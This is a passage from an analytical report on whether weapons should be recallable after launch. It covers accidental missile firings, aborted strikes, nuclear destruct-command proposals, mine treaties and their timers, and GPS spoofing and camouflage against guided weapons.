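- The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the BrahMos did not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism.
- Military officers and analysts quoted in The Wire's *India Needs to Come Clean on Accidental Firing of Missile* asked why nobody had used the missile's self-destruct or reprogramming option.
- Frank O'Donnell, a specialist on South Asian nuclear forces, said in South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O’Donnell* (2022) that test managers had more than enough time to destroy it within a minute of launch.

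O'Donnell assumed the missile was being tested. According to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, the air force later told the Delhi High Court that the missile had been in a road convoy taking part in an inspection, and that the convoy commander had failed to make sure the missiles' combat connectors were disconnected. The convoy may have had no test managers. If India, like Taiwan, fits destruct equipment only for tests, all three sources could be partly right.

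An abort command would have had minutes to work in each of these accidents, but someone with the authority to use it would have had to act quickly. India's response suggests that this cannot be taken for granted. Pakistani officials said India did not use the military hotline to warn them, and India waited two days to make a public statement.

These cases do not show how often accidents happen, because there is no public count of how many live missiles crews handle. Better precautions before launch might have prevented all three accidents at lower cost. After its accident, the Danish navy disconnected the cables to all its Harpoon launchers, and Taiwan's navy promised to redesign its missile system to prevent accidental launches.

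### Strikes called off in flight

Well-documented cases of an operator diverting a weapon in combat are rare. TheBlaze's *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact After They See Civilians* (2014) describes one from the war in Gaza, in which a video appears to show Israeli forces steering a missile away from a suspected militant because civilians had entered the area after launch. The Israeli military supplied the video and had good reason to choose a success. It had also called off bombing runs after spotting civilians, but a pilot can do that without a link to the bomb because it hasn't been released yet.

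The Israeli Spike missile is designed to let its operator steer it to another target or to none, or destroy it in flight, according to Asia Times. The same article describes the American attack on a railway bridge at Grdelica, Serbia, in 1999. The bridge had seemed empty, but a civilian train was crossing it when a missile hit, and ten people died by the article's count. A communication link could have saved them only if someone had seen the train in time to divert the missile.

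In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone had already fired a Hellfire missile at a white Corolla when the CIA realised that civilians were in the area, according to Newser's *CIA Warned About Civilians Seconds Before Drone Hit* (2021), which summarises CNN's reporting. The agency's warning reached the military seconds before impact, too late to save the ten civilians the missile killed, seven of them children.

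Observers had watched the car for about eight hours before the strike, the general who presented the findings said in a U.S. Department of War account. They had good pictures but misunderstood what they saw. All that time in contact did not correct the mistake, so a few more seconds of control would have helped only if the CIA's warning had come sooner. The Kabul strike therefore supports the case for sharing intelligence faster at least as much as the case for recall.

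Another possible abort took place over the Red Sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly fired at two American jets and shot one down. The missile aimed at the other jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it and fell into the sea, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the ship had switched off the missile's guidance. If it had, somebody aboard the ship may have saved two lives.

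Russia says it once stopped an attack by shooting down its own weapons. After President Vladimir Putin agreed in March 2025 to pause strikes on Ukrainian energy facilities, the Kremlin said that seven drones were already in the air and that air-defence missiles had destroyed six of them, according to Reuters. A fighter jet destroyed the seventh, according to The Week's *Did Russia falsely claim it shot down 7 of its drones* (2025).

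There is reason to doubt that Russia halted much of the attack by shooting down its own drones. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia claims it downed 7 own drones to uphold energy ceasefire* reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia launched as many as 145 drones and six missiles. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that energy facilities were among their targets. Even if the Kremlin's account is true, shooting down a drone is a poor substitute for recall, because it works only while the drone is within range of its own side's air defences.

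No armed force appears to publish how often it calls off a weapon after launch. These cases do not give a rate either, because armies publicise successful aborts and journalists investigate strikes that kill civilians. Neither has much reason to report the thousands of flights during which nothing changed.

### What an abort channel costs

An abort channel gives an enemy something to attack. Jamming it prevents recall if the weapon is designed to continue without a signal, and protects the target if the weapon is designed to abort without one.

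An abort order is easier to get through jamming than video is, because it can be a short code, sent slowly and repeated many times. A receiver built for a slow signal can ignore most of the noise that would drown out video. The weapon doesn't need to transmit anything, and the operator needs to transmit only to stop an attack. But someone then has to watch the target by other means, because the weapon sends back no pictures.

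An enemy might also imitate the abort order or capture the codes. Secret codes make imitation difficult, but they do not prevent a weapon's own users from aborting an attack by mistake. In June 2017, the US Navy was testing an SM-3 interceptor, a missile designed to destroy ballistic missiles. A sailor wrongly marked the incoming target as friendly, which made the interceptor self-destruct before it reached the target, according to the CSIS Missile Defense Project's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017).

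The model can also include false aborts, whether caused by the enemy or by mistake. Suppose they ruin one good attack in 100. On the 42-minute flight, recall prevents a wrongful strike 2.7% of the time, so the channel is worth having unless losing a good attack is more than 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful strike. On the 20-second flight, it is worth having only if a wrongful strike is at least 45 times as bad as losing a good attack. The one-in-100 figure is invented too, and an enemy who broke the codes could make it much higher.

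### A destruct command for nuclear missiles

The longest-running debate about this trade-off concerns nuclear missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. Nuclear bombers could be called back. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, President Dwight Eisenhower approved a system called Positive Control in 1958. It allowed American bombers to take off in a crisis and circle near the Arctic until they received orders to attack or return.

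Range safety officers can destroy a missile by remote control during a test flight, so the basic equipment exists. But Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put this equipment on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to blow them all up in mid-flight. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of the command, who said that a recall mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon.

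The physicist Sherman Frankel made the most detailed case for a destruct command in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). He pointed to a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that obliged the country responsible for an accidental or unauthorised launch to make "every effort" to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. When he wrote, the United States had still not deployed equipment that could do this.

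Frankel's system would work as follows:

1. Satellites or sensors near the launch site detect the launch and alert a control centre.
2. People with the authority to order a nuclear launch decide whether this one was authorised.
3. If it was not, they send the missile a secret code, normally through a satellite.
4. The missile destroys its warhead, preferably far above the Earth.
5. Meanwhile, they tell the threatened country where the missile is, so that it can watch the destruction.

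The threatened country must be able to see that a missile has been aborted, because it may otherwise retaliate. Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest option, but a disarmed missile looks the same on radar as a live one. Even a conventional explosion might be faked. Frankel therefore considered detonating the warhead in space at very low power, so that satellites could detect the X-rays. A cruise missile could instead turn towards the ocean and climb to a height where radar could track it more easily.

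He argued that an enemy would have almost no chance of guessing the code. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, the chance of a correct guess would be about one in 43 million.

Theft is a more serious danger, because a spy who obtained many codes could help an enemy destroy many missiles at once. Frankel proposed changing the codes regularly, storing them in separate places and splitting some between several sites. He accepted that these measures could not eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, had told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk."

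To answer that demand, Frankel added a "disable code". Once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack, they could send it to switch off the destruct system permanently, making a stolen destruct code useless. This protects a deliberate attack, but leaders who later discovered a mistake could no longer stop the missiles.

A mistaken launch is most likely when leaders act on a warning of incoming enemy missiles. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged such a warning to be false. Frankel would not send the disable code after a launch on warning, which would give leaders about 20 more minutes to check. But an enemy with stolen codes could also destroy the missiles during those minutes, so his proposal reduces the conflict between recall and security without removing it.

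Frankel found retired submarine commanders "extremely uncomfortable" with a destruct system, mainly because it could make their missiles more complicated and less reliable. He also raised the possibility that a president who could abort missiles in flight might "play chicken" by launching them as a threat. He thought 40 years of nuclear history made this unlikely, but no president in those years had that ability.

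The idea has returned several times. In 2001 former senator Sam Nunn proposed putting self-destruct devices on nuclear missiles, which he said would protect against accidental or unauthorised launches more cheaply and effectively than missile defence (Cole, 2001). Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, a technology executive, want the United States to include an abort link in Sentinel, its new land-based missile. They argue that modern encryption and radio design have made the old fear of sabotage outdated. A missile could receive an abort order for most of its flight, but hot gas around the warhead would block radio for about the last minute.

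Strategic Air Command's objection is weaker for conventional drones. Aborting one drone would save only one target, whereas an enemy who destroyed all of a country's nuclear missiles in flight might win a war. Giving each drone its own code would limit the damage from a captured code. But an army would have to share the codes with many crews near the front, where an enemy could capture the codes much more easily than at a guarded missile base.

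Playing chicken is dangerous with conventional weapons too. A commander who expects to be able to recall a drone may launch it on weaker information. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone is more dangerous than one the commander launched cautiously, knowing that nobody could stop it.

### Where recall matters most

Recall is worth most on long flights toward places where civilians or friendly troops may arrive, provided someone is watching the target and can send the order quickly. It is worth least in the last 20 seconds of an attack on a tank that an operator has already chosen.

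Recall can also be valuable on a short flight if one mistake could start a war. The BrahMos flew for only a few minutes, but Pakistan suspended all flights for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline air bases on high alert. The Federation of American Scientists warned that a similar accident could have been far more dangerous during a crisis like that of 2019, when India and Pakistan carried out air strikes on each other's territory. In such cases, paying for an abort system could be justified even if the chance of needing it is very small.

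To replace the invented rates with real ones, armed forces would need to record the following for each launch:

- the time between the last contact and the strike
- any reason to stop that appeared in that time, and when somebody on the attacking side learned of it
- any abort order, whether it arrived and whether the weapon obeyed
- any abort that ruined a proper attack

Researchers estimating the value of recall should include flights on which jamming cut the link, because those show what recall would have been worth had it been available. They should count separately the flights during which another drone or a reconnaissance team watched the target. If nobody was watching, a record that shows no change at the target may mean only that nobody saw one.

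A few months of careful records from one army might be enough to estimate how often there is a reason to stop a flight, since Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months of 2026. If observers watched about 5,000 short flights and found no reason to stop any of them, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.06%. For long flights, about 40 without a reason to stop would put the rate below 7% with the same confidence.

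## Land and sea mines, the oldest weapons that cannot be recalled

Armed forces used mines long before drones. A mine explodes when something sets it off, and nobody can recall it. The people who lay it usually leave, and months later it may explode under a tank, a tractor or one of their own trucks. The US directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, but governments have tried for more than a century to control them with limits set in advance, such as a timer that disables the mine or a chart that shows ships where not to sail. Supporters of drones that work without a communication link propose similar limits, so the record of mines is the best available test of whether such limits can replace recall.

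### What sets off a mine and who can stop it

A contact mine explodes when something touches it. On land this is usually a foot, a wheel or a leg catching a trip wire, and at sea it is a ship's hull. Once the mine is armed, the people who laid it can stop it only by going back to remove or destroy it.

An influence mine detects the magnetism, sound or vibration of a passing vehicle or ship, so it doesn't need to touch its target. Designers can make it somewhat selective, for example by setting it to ignore small boats, but its sensor can't detect nationality and may not distinguish a ferry from a troop transport of the same size. Unless the makers fitted a receiver for remote commands, nobody can stop the mine.

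A command-detonated mine explodes only when an operator sends a signal, often through a wire. The American Claymore, which throws fragments in one direction, can work this way. If someone cuts the wire, the mine does nothing, like a drone that aborts its attack when its link fails. But soldiers can also fit a Claymore with a trip wire, so that it fires when anyone walks into the wire. The US military has said it does not approve this use outside Korea, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report on American mines in the 1991 Gulf War by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

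Soldiers can set up the same mine so that a person controls it or so that nobody can stop it, much as a drone's software determines whether the drone is under human control.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking merchant ships after the fighting ended. Governments responded with the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Its first article forbids:

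- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them stops controlling them
- anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose from their moorings
- torpedoes that stay live after missing their target

The one-hour rule directly limits time out of contact and, unlike the US directive, specifies a number. An hour would be a much looser limit for a drone. In that time, a mine drifting at one knot travels less than two kilometres, while a drone flying at 40 metres per second covers 144 kilometres, so the area in which the drone might explode is about 6,000 times as large.

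The torpedo rule is closer to the problem of drones, because a torpedo also moves towards a target that somebody chose. The rule requires a torpedo to become harmless once it has missed, whereas a drone that loses its target and looks for another remains dangerous.

The rest of the convention is weaker. States that lay anchored mines promise to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time", which the convention does not define. If they stop watching a minefield, they must warn shipowners and other governments of the danger zone, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit". After the war, each state must do its utmost to remove its own mines. Countries whose mines did not meet the standard in 1907 had to convert them as soon as possible, with no fixed deadline.

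The convention also applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it. A later legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that this condition has kept the convention from strictly applying in any war since. The convention covers only contact mines, not the influence mines that modern navies use. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law. Rules for autonomous weapons could end up with the same gap if they are written around one kind of trigger, because they would not cover new kinds that engineers invent later.

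### Timers on scattered land mines

Artillery and aircraft can scatter land mines over ground that no soldier has visited. Nobody is there to put up a fence or record where each mine fell, so the rules rely on timers.

Amended Protocol II, agreed in 1996 under the same convention as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, requires two safety features in "remotely-delivered" anti-personnel mines. A self-destruct mechanism must blow up at least 90% of them within 30 days. A backup must disable the rest, usually because a battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 of the original mines still works after 120 days.

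If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain unexploded after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120. If all 1,000 remain, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them. The disabled mines still contain explosive, and a farmer or deminer who finds a mine cannot tell by looking whether it still works.

The protocol limits the failure rate but not the number of mines, so an army that scattered a million could leave 1,000 working after four months and still comply. The percentages are also design standards, so a mine can meet them on a test range and do worse in mud or sand.

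The protocol allows anti-personnel mines without these features only inside marked and protected minefields. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), adds that somebody must monitor these areas. The protocol thus requires either a time limit built into the weapon or human monitoring, whereas the ICRC wants both for autonomous weapons.

### American mines in the Gulf War

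The United States made its largest combat use of self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. According to GAO, US forces used about 118,000 of them, nearly all Gator mines, which aircraft drop in clusters. Soldiers set each mine to last four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Department of Defense said 99.99% of its mines self-destruct on time, which implies about 12 failures among the 118,000.

After the war, the Kuwaiti government hired an American company, CMS, to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. CMS reported 1,977 American mines that had failed to self-destruct in that sector alone, about 165 times the number expected for the whole war.

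The U.S. Department of Defense replied that the auditors had relied on assertions and speculation. It suggested that CMS had misidentified some munitions, and there is evidence for this. CMS counted 746 anti-tank mines of a type fired by artillery, although the Marines reported firing only 432. But the department offered no count of its own, and its project manager for mines, who had visited the clearance work, considered CMS's records thorough and accurate.

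Even without the disputed artillery mines, the CMS findings imply a failure rate about 90 times the official one. CMS also found 1,046 Gator mines in one sector, or 0.9% of the 116,770 that aircraft dropped throughout the war. That percentage leaves out any failures in other sectors.

Other official figures are also much higher than the department's claim:

| Source of the figure | Mines per 10,000 that fail to self-destruct |
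|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II, maximum after 30 days | 1,000 |
| Army study of artillery-fired anti-tank mines, 2000 | Over 700 or over 1,000, depending on the timer setting |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 200–500 |
| Gator mines that CMS found in one Kuwaiti sector | About 90 |
| Department of Defense's stated rate | 1 |

On these figures, the Gator easily met the protocol's 90% standard but may still have left more than a thousand unexploded mines in part of Kuwait. Nobody knows how many of them would have worked. CMS staff treated them all as dangerous, and reported seeing what they believed were Gator mines explode more than a year after the war with nothing near them. They suspected that the desert heat was the cause.

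In 2020 the U.S. Department of War, then called the Department of Defense, gave a more confident estimate, putting the chance of an American mine remaining active past its set period at six in a million. By 2002 it had tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines on a proving ground and found none still live. On its own, that result shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 45 in a million. To show a rate of six in a million by testing alone, the department would have to test about 500,000 mines without a failure. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that the stock was last replenished in 1997 and argues that mines this old fail at unpredictable rates.

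### Minefields that nobody recorded

Timers protect only people who know where the mines are and when they will expire. In the Gulf War, American ground troops often lacked this information. According to an Army report cited by GAO, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them. Units advancing into Iraq and Kuwait then found themselves driving through American minefields they had not known about. Getting the locations and timer settings to ground commanders was almost impossible, according to another report.

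The services attributed 81 of their casualties to mines, 35 of them to Iraqi mines and 46 to unidentified mines. They attributed none to American mines, but some of the unidentified mines may have been American. Unexploded cluster munitions, which behave like mines, caused at least 80 more casualties.

Many commanders reacted by avoiding mines. A joint report after the war said they "were afraid to use conventional and scatterable mines" because the mines might kill their own troops. They also worried about blocking ground they might need to cross. The services gave GAO no evidence that the 118,000 mines had killed any Iraqi soldiers, destroyed any vehicles or slowed any units. The mines might have done so unseen, and GAO did not set out to judge whether mines are useful.

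The Army had tried timers on scattered mines in a fast-moving campaign. After the war, some of its staff proposed improvements that included a communication link, which would let soldiers switch the mines on and off to open a lane for their own side.

### Sea mines from Haiphong to Hormuz

In the American mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, limits set in advance worked about as well as they ever have. President Richard Nixon announced the mining on television on 8 May 1972, as Navy aircraft were about to drop the mines. He gave foreign ships three daylight periods to leave before the mines became active. The mines also had timers that limited how long they stayed active. When the Navy swept the ports between February and July 1973, after the peace agreement, it set off only one mine, because most had already expired.

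The delay gave neutral crews who left in time much of the protection that recall would have given them. But the Navy still needed months of sweeping to show that the ports were safe, because shipping companies don't send vessels into a harbour on the assumption that every timer worked.

The second Hague rule, that anchored mines must become harmless when they break loose, failed in the Black Sea. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Turkish and Romanian navy divers disposed of live mines that had drifted far from the fighting, one of them near the Bosphorus. Russia said that storms had torn Ukrainian mines from their cables, while Ukraine accused Russia of setting mines adrift. In December 2023 a cargo ship heading to a Ukrainian port on the Danube hit a mine, and two of the crew were injured. Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria set up a joint group to clear the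 mines in January 2024.

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran began laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz, the channel through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister denied it. By April, the United States was pressing Iran to let more ships through, but American officials said Iran could not fully reopen the strait because it had lost track of its own mines. *Strait of Hormuz opening delayed because Iran can't find its own mines* (The Week, 2026) reports their account that Iran had laid the mines haphazardly, without systematic records, and that some had drifted. *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?* (Chihi, 2026) traces this claim to the New York Times.

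The American officials' account needs caution because they were speaking for the other side in the war. Tehran, which also had an interest in what it said, later said that it alone knew where the mines were (Kazianis, 2026, *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*). If the Americans were right, Iran could not have withdrawn its mines even if it had wanted to, and the Hague duty to warn ships of the danger zones would have been no use because Iran had never charted them.

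Clearing the routes took four and a half months by Kazianis' count. In late August Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, announced that divers, SEALs and aircraft had cleared the established shipping lanes. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, points out that Cooper did not say the whole strait was clear. That same day, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes.

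Traffic had not recovered either. An average of 138 ships a day passed through the strait in 2025, but US forces helped only 37 through on 25 and 26 August combined, and few others were sailing. Mines were not the only reason, because an unidentified projectile hit a tanker on 25 August. Still, a sea mine can stop a ship without exploding, and the mere belief that mines are present can do the same. The headline of *Mine warfare and mind games* (Finley, Toropin and McHugh, 2026) includes the remark that "you just have to make people believe that you've laid mines".

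### The Mine Ban Treaty and the states that left it

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also known as the Ottawa Convention, bans its members from using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, even those that reliably self-destruct. It allows command-detonated mines and anti-vehicle mines. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the treaty had 166 members before a recent series of withdrawals.

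The harm that led to the ban has not stopped. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that at least 58 states and territories are still contaminated, in some cases with mines from the world wars. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosives left over from wars killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest number since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria.

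Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Treaty on 27 December 2025, according to the demining charity MAG. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) records. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus.

Their stated reason was the Russian threat. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), four of the governments said that security in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". The ministers argued that going without mines had become more dangerous, but did not claim that mines had become safer. They promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war.

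*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a paper from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, explains the military case for mines and the timing of withdrawals from the treaty. Mines slow an attacker and push troops into places where artillery and drones can hit them. Dense minefields along Russia's defensive line, which was more than 800 kilometres long, helped blunt Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. The treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is fighting a war, so a government that expects to need mines has to leave in peacetime.

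Ukraine missed that chance. It told the UN that it was suspending the treaty from 17 July 2025 (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2025). The other members rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine's foreign ministry said that nobody could have foreseen the present circumstances when it joined. Delval and Rogers note that this is hard to argue about a treaty whose whole purpose is to restrain the use of mines in war.

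The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it has also loosened its policy. Abramson reports that in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed geographic limits on American forces' use of mines and let senior regional commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which have timers. The U.S. Department of War's *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* keeps the commitment to self-destruct and self-deactivation features on remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. Much of the policy's safety therefore depends on how often these features fail, which has been disputed since the Gulf War.

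The withdrawals from the mine ban matter for the negotiations on autonomous weapons because they suggest that the states most likely to need a weapon find a ban on it hardest to keep. About 160 members remain, so the withdrawals do not show that the ban has failed everywhere. As far as is known, the five states that left have not laid mines in peacetime, and the Baltic states plan to lay them only if fighting begins.

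### How far the comparison with drones goes

Mines and searching drones share two weaknesses. People set their limits before knowing who will enter the area, and the safeguards depend on dull tasks, such as recording a mission or passing on a timer setting, that soldiers skip when busy. An air force that failed to report 35 mine-laying missions might also fail to tell ground troops which fields its drones were searching.

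Anchored sea mines and buried land mines have the advantage of staying in place, so their owners can chart them, fence them off and remove them later. A drone, by contrast, can reach people who never went near its launch site.

Warnings also reduce the effectiveness of mines much less than that of drones. A minefield still works if the enemy knows about it and stays away, which is why Nixon could announce the mining of Haiphong on television. If a commander announced where and for how long a drone would search for trucks, the enemy would keep its trucks away.

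A flying drone poses a threat for less time than a mine because it comes down when its battery runs out. Its software can also filter out most civilian vehicles, whereas a simple anti-vehicle mine explodes under a school bus just as it does under an army truck.

A rough calculation shows how these differences offset each other. Suppose a mine explodes if any vehicle passes within five metres, and works for 15 days. A drone searches four square kilometres for half an hour, and mistakes one in 50 civilian vehicles for an army truck. Multiplying area by time gives the drone about 70 times the mine's exposure to civilian traffic, but because it attacks only one in 50 of those vehicles, it is about 1.4 times as dangerous to them. Without a timer, the mine becomes more dangerous than the drone after about three weeks, and after ten years it has been about 170 times as dangerous. These figures are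 invented, and they assume that traffic is spread evenly and that nobody has marked the minefield. The comparison suggests that a drone that expires within an hour is closer to a mine with a good timer than to the mines that still kill farmers decades after a war.

A drone that lands beside a road and waits for a target, with no link, loses much of this advantage. Its motors are off, so its battery can last far longer than in flight. It might legally be a mine, because the definition in *Amended Protocol II* covers munitions placed on or near the ground and designed to explode when a person or vehicle touches or approaches them. It is debatable whether that definition covers a drone that takes off again before it strikes. If the drone explodes where it sits and was designed mainly for use against people, the Mine Ban Treaty probably already bans it for member states.

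## Decoys and false signals

A mine stays where its owners put it, but an enemy can lure a self-steering drone or missile off course by falsifying its sensor data. If that happens, nobody can correct the weapon's course without a communication link.

Besides spoofing a weapon's navigation, an enemy can deceive its target recognition, so that the software overlooks a target or mistakes something else for one. An operator watching through the weapon's camera may notice either error, but only if the picture shows it.

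### Satellite navigation in Ukraine

The best-documented failures involve the Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS to coordinates its crew has chosen. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, gives its accuracy as better than ten metres. Ukrainian reports covered nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired near Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate was 55% in January 2023, according to Kyiv Post. It fell below 10% over the next few months, according to TurDef, and the Ukrainian evaluation blamed GPS jamming.

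Other satellite-guided weapons had similar trouble. A New York Times report carried by The Japan Times (2024) adds the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb and says Ukraine's forces stopped using the weapons. A Washington Post report in the Sun Journal also names the HIMARS rocket launcher. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* cites leaked US documents suggesting that Russian interference also affected GPS-guided JDAM bombs.

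Kyiv Post notes that either jamming or spoofing could have made the shells miss. If an Excalibur shell merely loses the satellite signal, it still has motion sensors, but their errors build up. A sensor that misreads acceleration by a thousandth of the force of gravity puts a weapon about 18 metres off after one minute and nearly 1.8 kilometres off after ten. A long-range drone flies for much longer than a shell, so losing the signal sends it much further off course, unless it has another way to find its position.

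Ukrainian drones attacking Russia have gone much further astray. On 7 May 2026 two of them flew 40 kilometres into Latvia and struck a fuel depot, damaging four empty tanks but injuring nobody (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Latvia's defence minister lost his job over the incident. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones. Latvian officials gave a similar explanation when another drone came down there in June (CBS News, *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot*).

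Höller calls Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia uses this tactic. But Ukraine had an obvious reason to blame Russia rather than admit that its own navigation had failed. Russia may also have pushed the drones off course without choosing where they went. The drones hit oil tanks, which Ukraine often targets in Russia. That could be chance, Russian aim, or onboard software that searched for tanks at the end of the flight.

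At least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on one night in November, during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). One of the drone alerts covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people.

A link would not necessarily have prevented these incidents. If the drone sends back the position it has calculated, its operator sees the same false coordinates. To discover the error, the operator needs information the spoofing has not affected, such as a radar track from the ground or video to compare with a map.

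### Navigation by camera

A weapon can also find its position by comparing camera images of the ground below with stored pictures, which requires no satellite signal that an enemy could jam or imitate. Some cruise missiles have long used a version of this called digital scene matching. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* mentions it as one technique that Russian disguises may be meant to defeat.

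A weapon that navigates by matching camera images to stored pictures needs a clear view of the ground. Cloud, fog and smoke can block that view, and one stretch of sea or snow looks much like another. The stored picture may be out of date if shelling has since flattened a village. The software can also match an image to the wrong place, for example if two road junctions look alike, and the weapon may then fly on with a false position, as if an enemy had spoofed it.

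Deceiving navigation that relies on the landscape's appearance along a whole route would mean physically changing many square kilometres of land, whereas one transmitter can send false satellite signals over a wide area. Disguising the target is far more practical because it is much smaller.

### Tyres, paint and inflatable tanks

Satellite images from August 2023 showed car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels, a Russian air base. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that "if you put tires on top of the wings", many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane", according to The Defense Post.

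The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. The Defense Post says only that confusing such weapons was the likely aim. Moore's remark is about the tyres' effect on recognition software in general, and does not show that they ever made a missile miss. Russia's Black Sea Fleet also repainted its warships around the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow, a cruise missile that recognises its target from an image. Large dark areas of heat-suppressing paint were probably meant to break up the ships' outlines, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*.

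A decoy presents a false target, such as an inflatable tank or the shape of an aircraft painted on a runway, whereas tyres and paint hide a real one. If a weapon attacks the decoy, the attacker loses the weapon and may believe it has destroyed the real target.

A successful disguise can be more dangerous to bystanders than a decoy. A weapon that finds no match may abandon the attack or attack something else. For example, if tyres hid a bomber from the Swedish drone software that ranks objects by importance, the software would pursue the next object on its list, which might be a fuel lorry with a civilian driver.

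Developers can retrain their software on pictures of aircraft covered in tyres but, as Xataka On points out, the enemy can then cover them with something else. People adapt faster. An operator told in the morning that the bombers now have tyres on them can look for tyres that afternoon. A good inflatable tank is harder for operators to recognise, because it is made to look like a tank to people as well as to software.

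### Research on misleading image recognition

Researchers also study patterns, called adversarial patches or adversarial camouflage, that confuse software without necessarily fooling a person. A car with such a pattern may look oddly decorated to a person, while a recognition program misses it or labels it as something else.

Much recent research concerns whether these patterns work outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) examines the move from computer images to real scenes viewed from the air. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) covers decals seen from almost directly above and the limits of real inks. *R-PGA* (2026) deals with camouflage for physical objects under changing light.

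In a digital test, researchers add a pattern to existing photographs and count how often the software fails. In a physical test, they put the pattern on a real object and film it from different distances and angles. A physical test is closer to combat because dirt, shadows and blur can spoil the pattern. The results also depend on whether the researchers designed the pattern against the same software they tested. An enemy seldom has a copy of a weapon's software, but it may recover one from a drone that failed to explode.

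The success rate per picture in such tests is a poor guide to the outcome of an attack. Suppose a pattern hides a truck in 90% of pictures, and a drone takes 20 pictures as it approaches. If the software's errors were independent from picture to picture, the truck would stay hidden throughout only about 12% of approaches. But successive pictures are very similar, so the same error may persist, and the truck could stay hidden throughout nearly 90% of approaches. Researchers would have to count complete approaches, including those in which the software turned from the truck to something else.

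These patterns exploit the way software processes images, so an operator with a clear picture has the advantage against them. The advantage shrinks if jamming has degraded the video or if the operator simply accepts the software's label.

### The loss of the Atlantic Conveyor

The Falklands War of 1982 shows what can happen when a deception succeeds. On 25 May, two Argentine naval jets approached a British fleet whose two aircraft carriers were essential to retaking the islands. The jets carried Exocets, anti-ship missiles that fly low over the sea and use radar to find a ship near the end of their flight. The *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that the British government had taken over to carry helicopters and supplies, was near the carriers. It had no launchers for chaff, the clouds of metallic strips that ships use to create false radar targets.

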